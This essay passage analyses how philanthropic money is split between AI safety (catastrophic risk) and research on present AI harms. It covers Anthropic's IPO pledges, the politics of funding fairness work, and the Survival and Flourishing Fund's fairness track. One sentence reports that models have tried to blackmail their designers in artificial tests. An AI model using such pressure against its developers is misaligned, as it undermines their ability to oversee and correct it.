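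Donors had launched similar efforts before Humanity AI. In 2017 donors including the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman created a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, which backed the Harvard and MIT centre. In November 2023 ten foundations, several of them now in Humanity AI, pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Adding these pledges together would be misleading, because a foundation may count one grant towards more than one pledge.

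In Europe, 18 partners have pledged €10 million to a fund for public-interest groups. The fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026).

Governments fund some of this work too. ReDDDoT, a programme the US National Science Foundation runs with Ford and other private partners, supports the responsible design of new technology. Its first awards went to 44 teams, but the programme also covers biotechnology and disaster mitigation. Almeida says the foundation spends over $700 million a year on AI research, only a fraction of it on ethics and social impact. That support has also become less dependable. In April 2025 the foundation announced it was ending grants it no longer considered priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation.

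Company spending is harder to count. Almeida says Microsoft and Meta invest heavily in their own responsible-AI teams but gives no figures. AI companies also employ many alignment researchers, so including company spending would raise both totals. A company's own fairness team is also a poor substitute for an outside auditor. For example, IBM and Microsoft already had people who could test their facial-analysis systems when Buolamwini and Gebru published the systems' error rates.

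Other large programmes sound relevant but do not fund research into AI's present harms. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million in 2026 to 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism, after setting up a similar fund in 2025. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the aim is to explore how AI can strengthen the groups' work. A charity that uses AI to help people apply for disability benefits may do a lot of good, but it is not investigating whether an agency's software wrongly rejects their claims.

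Humanity AI, ReDDDoT and the European fund together provide about $120 million a year, assuming Humanity AI spends its pledge evenly. Existential-risk funders gave four or five times as much in 2025 and expect to give more than twelve times as much in 2026. The $120 million leaves out smaller donors and, more importantly, the universities that pay most FAccT researchers' salaries. But even if the true figure were $500 million a year, AI safety would still get three times as much in 2026. The $120 million also covers far more than present-harms research, while most of the safety money goes to the problems Karnofsky called neglected.

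### What Anthropic's flotation may add

The gap could widen much further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026. The company, its staff and its founders have made charitable commitments that all depend on the share price.

Anthropic put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, and the company matches each pledged share with one or three of its own, depending on how long the employee has worked there. Using an estimate by TechCrunch, Canelakes (2026) calculates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the fund, pledges and matches come to roughly $136 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Each extra dollar on the share price adds about $1.6 billion to that total. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but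 Anthropic's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Little of this money can reach charities soon. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to a charity. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

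No one knows how much will go to catastrophic risk, but there are reasons to expect a lot. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient Giving now runs funds that outside donors can join, including one for AI safety, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding early partly so that organisations will be ready to use a possible wave of new donations. But some observers quoted by Pollard hope for money to fight extreme poverty, and a director of research on wild animals expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

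Anthropic's own fund may not favour work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effect on workers as its example, and the company had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that effect. It is one of the subjects Karnofsky ranked second in 2016.

If donors spent even 1 per cent of the $136 billion on AI safety each year, they would add nearly $1.4 billion to the roughly $1.5 billion that existential-risk funders expect to give in 2026. Under the logarithmic formula, the next dollar for AI safety would then be worth only slightly more than half as much as it is now.

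### Does the argument still hold?

Critics can fault even the comparison above for treating each side as a single field, because a large total for "public-interest AI" may hide subjects that get almost nothing. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund received 325 proposals for grants to hold people accountable for harmful uses of AI. It says it had "an abundance of strong work to choose from", but it could fund only 15 proposals. That is under 5 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition.

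A high rejection rate is weak evidence, since an open call can attract many poor applications. Also, if a donor divides a field into ten equal parts, each part has a tenth of the money and a tenth of the benefit, so k/F stays the same. The next dollar does more good in a subfield than in the field as a whole only if the subfield's share of the benefit is larger than its share of the money. If independent audits could provide a fifth of the benefit of present-harms research but got a twentieth of the money, the next dollar spent on them would do four times as much good as the field's average. Nobody has good estimates of these shares, but a funder that takes neglectedness seriously would want to look for such cases, as existential-risk funders do within AI safety.

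The two sides also seem to have different shortages. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own lack of staff is the main limit on its impact. An extra dollar does less good when the shortage is of people. The European fund has applicants waiting for money. Coefficient Giving would reply that money can ease a shortage of people by paying for training and higher salaries. In 2025 it also argued that new donors could do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' last grants, because some groups need a mix of funders or do not suit Good Ventures. That argument supports bringing in different donors more than it supports Good Ventures giving more to AI safety itself.

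The comparison Karnofsky made in 2016 is now badly out of date, as he expected. Coefficient Giving has since moved towards some of the subjects he ranked second. Its 2026 call on AI and wellbeing covers economic outcomes as well as health, and fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) reports that single grants could reach $10 million. Part of Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI is for new work on the economics of AI. But both concern how more powerful AI may affect an economy, and neither is a programme on discrimination or wrongful decisions by systems already in use.

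When accused of relying on old figures, existential-risk funders can fairly point out that their own grants are the main reason the balance changed. If they had divided their money evenly between the two fields, work on catastrophic risk might still be short of money, because foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have shown no sign of paying for it on a similar scale. A donor whose interests few others share has some reason to specialise. This justifies giving most of the money to AI safety, but it is a weaker reason to give none to present harms, especially now that one safety grant can exceed the yearly budget of every public-interest programme in the table.

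The case for ranking AI safety above present-harms research has to rest mostly on importance, because tractability doesn't support it. Karnofsky called tractability his biggest reservation about AI risk, and Muehlhauser was still unsure of it three years later. Present-harms researchers can sometimes point to results, such as the fall in error rates for darker-skinned women after the *Gender Shades* audit. AI safety also receives more than twelve times as much money, so the next dollar there does more good only if k is more than twelve times larger for AI safety.

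Many existential-risk funders would consider that test easy to pass. Even counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, grants that lower the chance of extinction by one in a million save 8,000 lives on average. But if the same grants lower it by only one in a billion, they save eight. No experiment can show which figure is closer, and the ranking of causes depends on the answer. Karnofsky called much of the reasoning behind his own estimates "highly debatable", found that the people he consulted disagreed widely about the danger of accidents, and worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement might be reinforcing his views.

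Funders can reply that the evidence increasingly supports them. Coefficient Giving points to models that have tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests, and to OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 as a high risk for biological and chemical misuse. These examples make a catastrophe easier to take seriously, but they are much less useful for estimating how far a given grant would reduce the chance of one, which also affects k.

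Some critics would reject the calculation altogether, because it measures a wrongful accusation of fraud and a tiny change in the chance of extinction on the same scale and favors the larger number. Someone who thinks a person wronged by a government program has a claim to redress, whatever else the money could buy, will not accept that a large enough k settles the matter. A funder can answer that any donor with a limited budget has to turn some people away, as Humanity AI's foundations did when they chose education, work and the arts for their open call.

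## Do politics and reputation also keep these funders away from AI ethics?

Politics and reputation have both affected what existential-risk funders pay for, but no large funder appears to have publicly given either as a reason for leaving out AI ethics. Critics who suspect such a motive often conflate two worries. One is that people see fairness as a left-wing cause, so AI safety would lose conservative support if its donors also funded fairness research. The other is that a badly chosen grant could damage a funder's standing with AI researchers or government officials. The evidence consists of funders' official explanations, remarks by their staff and donors, and inferences by outsiders. The official explanations are the strongest of these, and they support the critics' suspicion the least.

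### Fairness as a left-wing cause

Partisan coding is the association of a topic with one political side, whatever its content. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* gives the clearest account of it by a funder. The fund added its freedom and fairness panels in 2024, explaining that in today's political climate the main champions of some values are all on the left or all on the right. Such values are hard to represent "through a bipartisan consensus", even if everyone would benefit from them, so they may get less support than they deserve.

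Suppose ten evaluators of mixed politics have to agree on a list of grants. Three rank an audit of policing software first, and two think it is a partisan project. The audit will probably lose to a proposal that is no one's favorite but raises no objections, even if all ten evaluators believe in fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to avoid this by having a panel of people who care about fairness judge applications on that basis. It also said that the panel was not there to support left-leaning causes in general.

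The one funder that has described the problem in public responded by making room for fairness, though this doesn't show what the panel funded. The fund did not say that its main panel had been passing over good fairness projects, and it was writing about values, not the research field called AI ethics. Its explanation is also hard to apply to Open Philanthropy, where two people can usually approve a grant without the agreement of a mixed panel, though they can still worry about how the grant will look.

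People who do not control grants have been blunter. A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists wrote that AI ethics is seen as left-wing and that associating with it was one of the most likely ways for AI safety to become a partisan issue. The writer cited American gun control, which had been mostly about crime prevention until the National Rifle Association changed course in 1977 and made it a question of identity. The writer warned that if one party came to oppose AI safety in the same way, laws to reduce catastrophic risk could become almost impossible to pass or keep. The writer advised safety groups neither to join the ethics community nor to oppose it, but admitted having no expertise in how issues become political.

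*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a broader case for the same caution. It says AI safety already has trouble looking neutral, because "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing, so it asks supporters to resist arguing in public about other causes. By this reasoning, a safety group should keep quiet about all contested subjects, not only fairness.

In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that reducing catastrophic risk was not an inherently liberal or conservative goal, and that almost all the American policy work the organisation supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But most people in the field were personally left of centre and had mostly left-leaning contacts, so the team considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". A grantmaker trying to win over conservatives has a reason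 to avoid projects that look left-wing, though the staff member did not say so or mention AI ethics.

The same staff member did describe a political restriction, but it affected the right. Good Ventures, the main donor, had told Open Philanthropy that it was not a suitable funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Outside critics had already claimed that the foundation avoided anything even slightly right of centre, which the staff member called a large exaggeration, adding that the limits were fuzzy. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of such work, case by case. A simple fear of looking left-wing does not explain the foundation's choices, although a foundation could avoid both conservative advocacy and fairness research.

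### Standing with AI researchers

In 2016, catastrophic risk was the subject that could embarrass a funder. When Holden Karnofsky made the case for working on it, he warned that "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good", and Open Philanthropy published his reasons.

Karnofsky worried that publicizing the risks of AI could lead to exaggerated news stories and then to bad regulation, as Open Philanthropy had already feared in 2015. He thought many AI researchers would oppose such regulation and might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks, so funders could drive off the people best placed to help. He also feared that if funders promoted lines of research without support from leading researchers, people would take all risk-focused work less seriously.

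He worried at the time that regulation might slow the development of systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or push research underground or abroad. He was also wary of paying people to think and talk about misuse, because they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible.

Open Philanthropy's remedy was to stay close to the researchers. Its staff had requested 35 conversations with AI researchers they did not know well, especially sceptics, and had held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than expected, although a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky added that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition if nontechnical staff had chosen the winners.

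These are a funder's own words, so they are good evidence that it cared about its standing, but Karnofsky didn't connect them to fairness. The worry about regulation could easily have counted against present-harms research, since people who show that a bank's software discriminates often go on to demand new rules. But fairness was becoming a respectable subject in computer science, with public research money behind it, so a funder worried about researchers' respect might have made a few fairness grants for that reason alone.

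The objection to regulation has not lasted. In its later call on AI governance, Open Philanthropy invited detailed policy proposals, including rules that AI companies might have to follow. The staff member who wrote about conservative audiences also thought the leading companies needed substantial regulation.

In the same call, Open Philanthropy said it would judge applicants on whether they had a plausible route to reducing catastrophic risk, their track record and judgement, and the project's risks, cost and scale. Political balance and reputation were not on the list, although a grantmaker could consider either under "project risks". Since the call was limited to work relevant to catastrophe, staff could reject an audit of hiring software as out of scope without considering politics or reputation. If there was a political motive, it would rarely be visible in individual decisions.

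### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas within its existing causes, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one cause. The foundation said it had expanded too quickly and was stretched too thin, because each new area took a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on work "on which our leaders feel more bought in". It also said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

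Good Ventures did not mention politics or reputation, and it did not list the areas it would not fund. Open Philanthropy said its staff had wanted to explore whether AI systems could themselves deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work. People who followed the grants named other areas, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates such as shrimp. Nobody in the discussion named research on bias or discrimination, which had never been a significant part of the portfolio.

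When Dustin Moskovitz answered questions about the decision online, one critic guessed that he and Cari Tuna were avoiding work that was "weird" or might hurt their public reputation. Moskovitz at first agreed with much of this and added that such work could also hurt the wider effective altruism movement. He later withdrew the comment because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources more limited than money.

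Moskovitz gave an example of a donor being blamed for a grantee's other work. In 2019 the foundation funded a group that later, in unrelated work, backed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city held Moskovitz responsible, although he said he had not even voted for Boudin, and a public statement did little to change their minds. He had once thought that giving a lump sum to an independent grantmaker might protect a donor from such blame, but colleagues persuaded him that critics would not care who made the final choice.

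Moskovitz's own account shows that political blame was a real burden to him. It also weakens the common suggestion that Good Ventures could keep its distance by supporting fairness research through an intermediary. But he also said he was willing to bear such burdens for work he believed in, and gave the example of his national political work, which he did despite anxiety about possible retribution. By this account, his decisions depended mostly on whether he was convinced the work was worth the trouble.

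Fairness research also doesn't carry the reputational risk he described. He worried that research on AI consciousness would make people think of *Terminator* films when they heard about AI safety. A study of error rates in commercial software would not do that, and many people outside effective altruism would find it easier to understand than most of what the foundation already paid for.

The announcement did affect present-harms research in a more ordinary way, because Good Ventures said that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. A programme on discrimination or wrongful automated decisions would have been a new cause, so it would have needed an exception even if everyone at the foundation had liked the idea. The foundation later relaxed this restriction at least partly. By October 2025 it was open to supporting research on the moral status of AI, and in 2026 Coefficient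 Giving launched its call on AI and wellbeing.

### Two governments distance themselves from "bias"

Governments have made fairness a more awkward subject for organisations that want to work with officials. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

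Officials disagreed with outsiders about how much had changed. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the announcement a significant departure from its original 2023 mandate, which had included social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". Either way, ministers had made a point of disowning one subject mostly associated with the left and another often raised by the right.

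President Trump went further in an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It tells federal agencies to buy a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, only if it meets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the supplier must pay for removing the model.

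Trump's main example of ideology was diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. His definition of DEI covered changes to how models depict race and sex, and concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". It also covered discrimination by race or sex, which many fairness researchers are trying to find. He complained that an AI model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures.

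Under the order, a researcher could still measure whether a chatbot gives worse answers to Black users, but a company that retrained its chatbot in response might have to show that it had corrected an error rather than imposed an ideology. The order is still taking effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and told them that compliance was mandatory.

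These two government decisions are not evidence of what any donor was thinking. The order applies to federal purchasing, not to charities or their research. Neither decision can be the original cause, because the grant programmes of 2015 and 2018 had already left out discrimination. At most, the decisions give funders a new reason to keep leaving it out. A nonprofit that advises officials in London or Washington might now prefer not to have a fairness project on its website, and a donor who values that access might agree. This is an outsider's guess, since no funder has said so. A donor could also conclude the opposite, because a subject becomes more neglected when governments withdraw from it.

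### What caution costs

Avoiding AI ethics can protect AI safety from enemies, but it can also lose the field allies. In a reply to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, one reader pointed out that some writers respected on the left, such as Mike Monteiro and Sam Kriss, already fear that AI could kill everyone. The reader thought more would follow if people from AI safety joined them. The reader conceded that the left concentrates on present harms, but called it "very wrong" to refuse an alliance for that reason while courting a right that was friendly to the AI industry.

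Other effective altruists have questioned nonpartisanship. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that nonpartisan norms, including in funding decisions, may do more harm than people realise, because research that depends on understanding politics does not get done. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a left-leaning writer fears a split between left and right as much as anyone, but has "zero interest" in pretending to be conservative. A movement may lose such people if it asks them to keep quiet about discrimination.

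Supporters of caution have a good answer, at least in the United States, where most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes and one party rarely has that many. A safety bill that only Democrats support will therefore usually fail, however enthusiastic they are. More support from people who care about fairness helps little if it loses the few Republican votes that the bill needs.

That answer assumes that an issue loses support on one side when the other side adopts it. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that popular issues don't lose support this way. For example, Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan attack because the tariffs were unpopular and the attacks were hurting him. When Senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, many right-wing commenters said they disliked him but agreed. On this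 view, donors should fund groups on both left and right that can reach large audiences.

These are a few hand-picked cases, but voters do seem to care about AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states. AI safety is now part of electoral politics too. By Gage's count, political action committees linked to AI safety and to populist critics of AI spent $44.4 million on the elections, against $27.9 million from the technology industry's side. The people behind those committees may not be the grantmakers who turn down fairness research.

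garrison limits the argument to issues that are already prominent and popular, and present harms differ widely in this respect. Cameras that track drivers and data centres that go up next to people's homes annoy voters of both parties. Differences in error rates between racial groups fall much closer to what Trump attacked in his order. Fear of partisan coding might therefore explain some reluctance to fund fairness research, but it is a much weaker excuse for leaving out surveillance.

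## What happened when one funder opened a track for fairness?

The fairness track of Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is the closest thing to a test of what an existential-risk funder supports when it opens a track for fairness. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, which totaled $53 million, the fairness evaluators recommended about $4 million. Roughly $700,000 of that went to people who clearly work in AI ethics, and most of the rest went to AI governance, public participation and technical research.

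The fund publishes each panel's recommendations separately, so outsiders can see which grants depended on the fairness evaluators, even though the track was not a controlled experiment. The figures explain fairly well why those evaluators had so little to give in 2025, but they explain less well why AI ethics got only a small part of that money.

### How the fund divides its money

Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund go first to "speculators", people chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers to make quick grants. Since 2024 an applicant has needed a speculation grant to be sure of consideration in the main round. Evaluators can bring in an application without one, but the fund says this is rare. It has no specialist speculators for its tracks, so a project on discrimination has to persuade the same people as a project on alignment.

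The twelve evaluators, six on the main track and three each on fairness and freedom, then draw their curves, and any of them can support any applicant. Tallinn's own curves set how much money each evaluator will control. Mowshowitz (2024), who served on the freedom track, describes the last step in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. The software goes through the evaluators in turn, and each gives $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most, given what each applicant has already received. This repeats until every evaluator's money is gone.

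Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar for an ethics laboratory at 10 points and the first dollar for a policy institute at 6. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000 for the laboratory and $300,000 for the institute. If Tallinn gives this evaluator $80,000 and nobody else supports either applicant, the laboratory gets all of it, because every dollar before that point is worth more there than the institute's first dollar. With $220,000, the laboratory gets $120,000 and the institute gets $100,000, because the next dollar would then be worth 4 points at either.

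Tallinn settles the evaluators' budgets only at the end, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by someone who served on the main track in 2026.

### The totals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in advance what each group of evaluators would recommend. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports the 2024 results.

| Evaluators | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
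|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $3–10 million | $11.78 million | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Fairness | $1–3 million | $2.26 million | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Freedom | $1–3 million | $3.29 million | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Simulated average of all twelve | none | $1.69 million | none | $3.58 million |
| Whole round | $5–15 million | $19.01 million | $10–20 million | $34.33 million |

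The round grew by about 80 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but the fairness evaluators' total fell by a fifth, so their share of the round dropped from 12 per cent to 5 per cent. In 2025 the three freedom evaluators started with the same estimate as the fairness evaluators and recommended nearly eight times as much.

The $14 million freedom figure includes large recommendations for AI safety groups, so it doesn't measure spending on civil liberties. The freedom evaluators' largest recommendation in 2025 was $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and another $1,002,000 went to PIBBSS, which supports alignment research. When Mowshowitz asked in 2024 how much weight to give freedom, he was told "some, but not to the exclusion of other factors". He found few applications with a strong case based on freedom, so he ranked those higher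 and otherwise backed what he thought were the best causes. The fairness evaluators may have treated their theme just as loosely.

Applicants could also label their own projects, and the 2025 results look very different by those labels. About 42 per cent of the money went to projects that applicants said served fairness. Applications labelled fairness only received $3.6 million, more than three times as much as those labelled freedom only. Those labelled with both values received $10.71 million, and those labelled with neither received $18.91 million.

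The fairness evaluators recommended $1.8 million in total, so at least half the money for fairness-only applications came from elsewhere in the process. Other evaluators were evidently willing to fund projects with that label. But applicants chose their own labels and had a reason to claim as many values as they plausibly could. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also says that evaluators crossed track boundaries so often in 2025 that the totals by track are less informative than they might be.

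### Who received the fairness evaluators' money

The fund describes nearly all these awards as "general support", so they can only be classified by what the recipients usually do. The table covers only the fairness evaluators' recommendations, which went to 14 recipients in 2024 and 21 in 2025.

| Recipients' main work | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics research | $536,000 | $170,000 |
| Legal reform and litigation | $263,000 | $0 |
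| AI governance, standards and policy | $678,000 | $827,000 |
| Public participation and human values | $419,000 | $311,000 |
| Wider access to AI, and safety work in Africa and Asia | $0 | $219,000 |
| Technical AI research | $317,000 | $202,000 |
| Other or unclear | $42,000 | $67,000 |

The largest sum in 2025, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. Its awards from all evaluators came to $756,000, but $696,000 of that was a matching pledge that paid 25 cents for each dollar from other donors. The centre had to raise almost $2.8 million by the end of September 2026 to collect the full amount.

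The next-largest grant, $195,000, went to the AI & Democracy Foundation for its work on giving the public a say in decisions about AI. FAR AI, a technical safety group, and Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University got $170,000 each. Wang studies fairness in machine learning, and her lab is the only recipient in 2025 that clearly belongs to AI ethics. Its grant was 9 per cent of the fairness evaluators' money and about 0.5 per cent of the round.

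A few other recipients come close to present-harms research. The ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety and governance, got $79,000, and the Centre for AI Security and Access got $111,000. Both are relevant to who benefits from AI and who has a say in it, but neither mainly investigates harm done by existing systems. EthicsNet's Creed.Space tries to equip AI systems with people's values, which is machine ethics rather than research on present harms. The fairness evaluators recommended $1,000 for it.

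The 2024 list was much closer to what an AI ethics researcher might have hoped for. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, who uses machine learning to study inequality in health care and policing, got $365,000. The Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab at the University of Rhode Island, which works on fair machine learning, got $163,000. JUSTICE, apparently the British law-reform charity, got $258,000. Foxglove, a British group that takes governments and technology companies to court, got $5,000. Brown University's AI Governance Lab got $326,000, which the table counts as governance but may well belong under ethics. Moving it would raise the ethics share for 2024 from 24 to 38 per cent.

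One of the largest awards to ethics that year came from a speculator rather than the fairness evaluators. A laboratory at the Australian National University that studies the moral and political philosophy of AI received a speculation grant of $480,000. The evaluators later recommended only $32,000 for it, including $8,000 from the fairness track, but the laboratory kept the larger sum under the fund's rules.

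The separate track changed who got money. In 2024 Pierson, the Rhode Island and Brown laboratories, JUSTICE and Foxglove had no support from any evaluators outside it or from the simulated average, and neither did Wang's lab in 2025. Without the fairness evaluators, Wang would probably have had only a $40,000 speculation grant, and the others nothing. Evaluators could publicly disown grants, but none disowned any of these, although a few other grants were disowned, including one to the Charter Cities Institute.

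### Why the fairness evaluators had so little to give

One explanation is that the funder received few good applications for fairness projects. If the evaluators had run out of projects worth funding, they would have stopped making grants before the money ran out, and a larger budget would not have led them to fund more.

The fund tested something close to this by simulating larger budgets. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), an extra $5 million gives Cornell another $60,000, and an extra $15 million gives it $130,000. Only the fairness evaluators had backed Wang's lab in the actual round, so most of the extra money would probably have come from them. They had spent their whole budget but still saw value in giving the lab more.

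The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), a similar exercise for the previous year, suggests the same conclusion. An extra $10 million would have brought another $190,000 to Brown, $120,000 to Rhode Island and $110,000 to Berkeley.

The 2025 total was therefore low mainly because Tallinn chose to defer so little to the fairness evaluators. His reasons are unknown, because the fund doesn't publish his curves. He may have found their reasoning less convincing than that of the freedom evaluators, or thought their favourite projects did less to lower the risk of extinction. The hours they put in may also have mattered, since *SFF is very suboptimal* says that evaluators who work longer tend, indirectly, to end up with larger budgets.

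### Why most of it went to other fields

The fund's idea of fairness covers more than AI ethics does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) calls a society fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". It also calls making AI serve fairness and freedom an "indispensable stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity". An evaluator who took that link to future risks seriously could reasonably prefer a governance institute to an audit of hiring software.

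The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) lists similarly broad objectives for the track: to empower the global majority (people outside the rich Western countries), to resist monopoly in advanced AI, to prevent conflicts and abuses of power based on unfair discrimination, and to widen representation in the governance and benefits of AI. Research on discrimination qualifies, along with many other kinds of work.

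This helps explain why governance groups did well in both years. It can't explain why ethics research fell from 24 to 9 per cent of the fairness evaluators' money, because the objectives stayed the same. The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice to its staff about the 2025 round, lists them in almost identical words.

A bigger change was in how recipients got into the round. In 2024 about 83 per cent of the fairness evaluators' money went to eight recipients listed without a speculation grant, among them Pierson, JUSTICE, Foxglove and the Brown and Rhode Island laboratories. Only one other recipient in the whole round was listed without one. The fairness evaluators presumably used their power to bring in applications that the speculators had not backed. The fund also allowed them to invite organisations to apply.

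In 2025 the fairness evaluators gave all but $5,000 of their money to groups that already held speculation grants. Evaluators could still admit groups without one, and six such groups received money across the whole round. The fairness evaluators supported only one of them, CivAI, which demonstrates the dangers of AI to officials and the public. None of the eight outsiders from 2024 was among the 2025 recipients.

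The contrast suggests that AI ethics did better when evaluators looked beyond the applicants the speculators had approved, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators stopped doing so. They may have looked again and found nobody, or decided that the approved applicants were better. The fund names all three fairness evaluators for 2025: Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár have written together about the scope of AI safety. For 2024 the fund names only Solaiman, so outsiders can't tell whether the other two evaluators were the same people in both years.

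Personal taste surely played some part. Under the turn-by-turn method, a small budget goes to an evaluator's favourites first, so the large sum for the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that at least one fairness evaluator rated it highly. Two things weaken this inference. The published total combines the allocations of three people, to whom Tallinn may have given very different budgets. In 2025 the software also boosted applicants who accepted matching pledges, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. The Centre for the Governance of AI and FAR AI both accepted them, while Wang's lab did not.

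There may also have been few ethics applicants to choose from. In 2025 the evaluators had about 120 proposals, according to the organiser's reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, and nearly 90 of them, about three in four, received some funding. Most of the selection must therefore have happened earlier, when groups decided whether to apply and speculators decided whom to support. Some ethics researchers refuse money from such donors. Others may have met obstacles at their own universities. The University of Southern California allowed only one faculty member to apply in 2025 and held an internal contest for the place.

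Applicants whom nobody in the fund's circle knew were at a further disadvantage. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to assess in 2024 and read most of them once. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or he could verify an impressive result himself. Asked whether this favours insiders, he answered, "Oh, hell yes". He tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough. A fairness lab with an excellent reputation at the FAccT conference might be unknown to nearly everyone involved in the assessment.

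The fund does not publish rejected applications or the evaluators' curves, so outsiders cannot tell whether few ethics researchers applied or the evaluators preferred other work. A list of the rejected applications would largely answer that question. If twenty fairness laboratories had applied in 2025 and only Wang's had won support, the likely cause would be the preferences of the evaluators or the speculators. If only Wang's had applied, the fund could fairly say that it had supported every ethics laboratory that applied.

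### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the fairness track for 2026, with three evaluators and the same budget of $2–4 million, and planned to announce the results in September. There was more competition, with about 200 proposals. The fund told speculators to keep the tracks' aims in mind, because projects it would once have passed over might now have a chance. Applicants still needed a speculation grant to guarantee entry.

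The fund also opened separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2–4 million and its own expert evaluators. Unlike the fairness evaluators, the climate evaluators consider only applications to their own round, so climate projects don't compete with AI safety groups for that round's money. A similar round for present-harms research would be a better test of the fund's interest in it.

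According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund also recently tried out eligibility rules meant partly to stop a large fraction of its money going to "advocacy" projects. Depending on how the fund applies them, these rules could count against some present-harms groups, such as Foxglove, which combines lawsuits over harmful software with public campaigns.

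## Have AI ethics researchers turned this money down?

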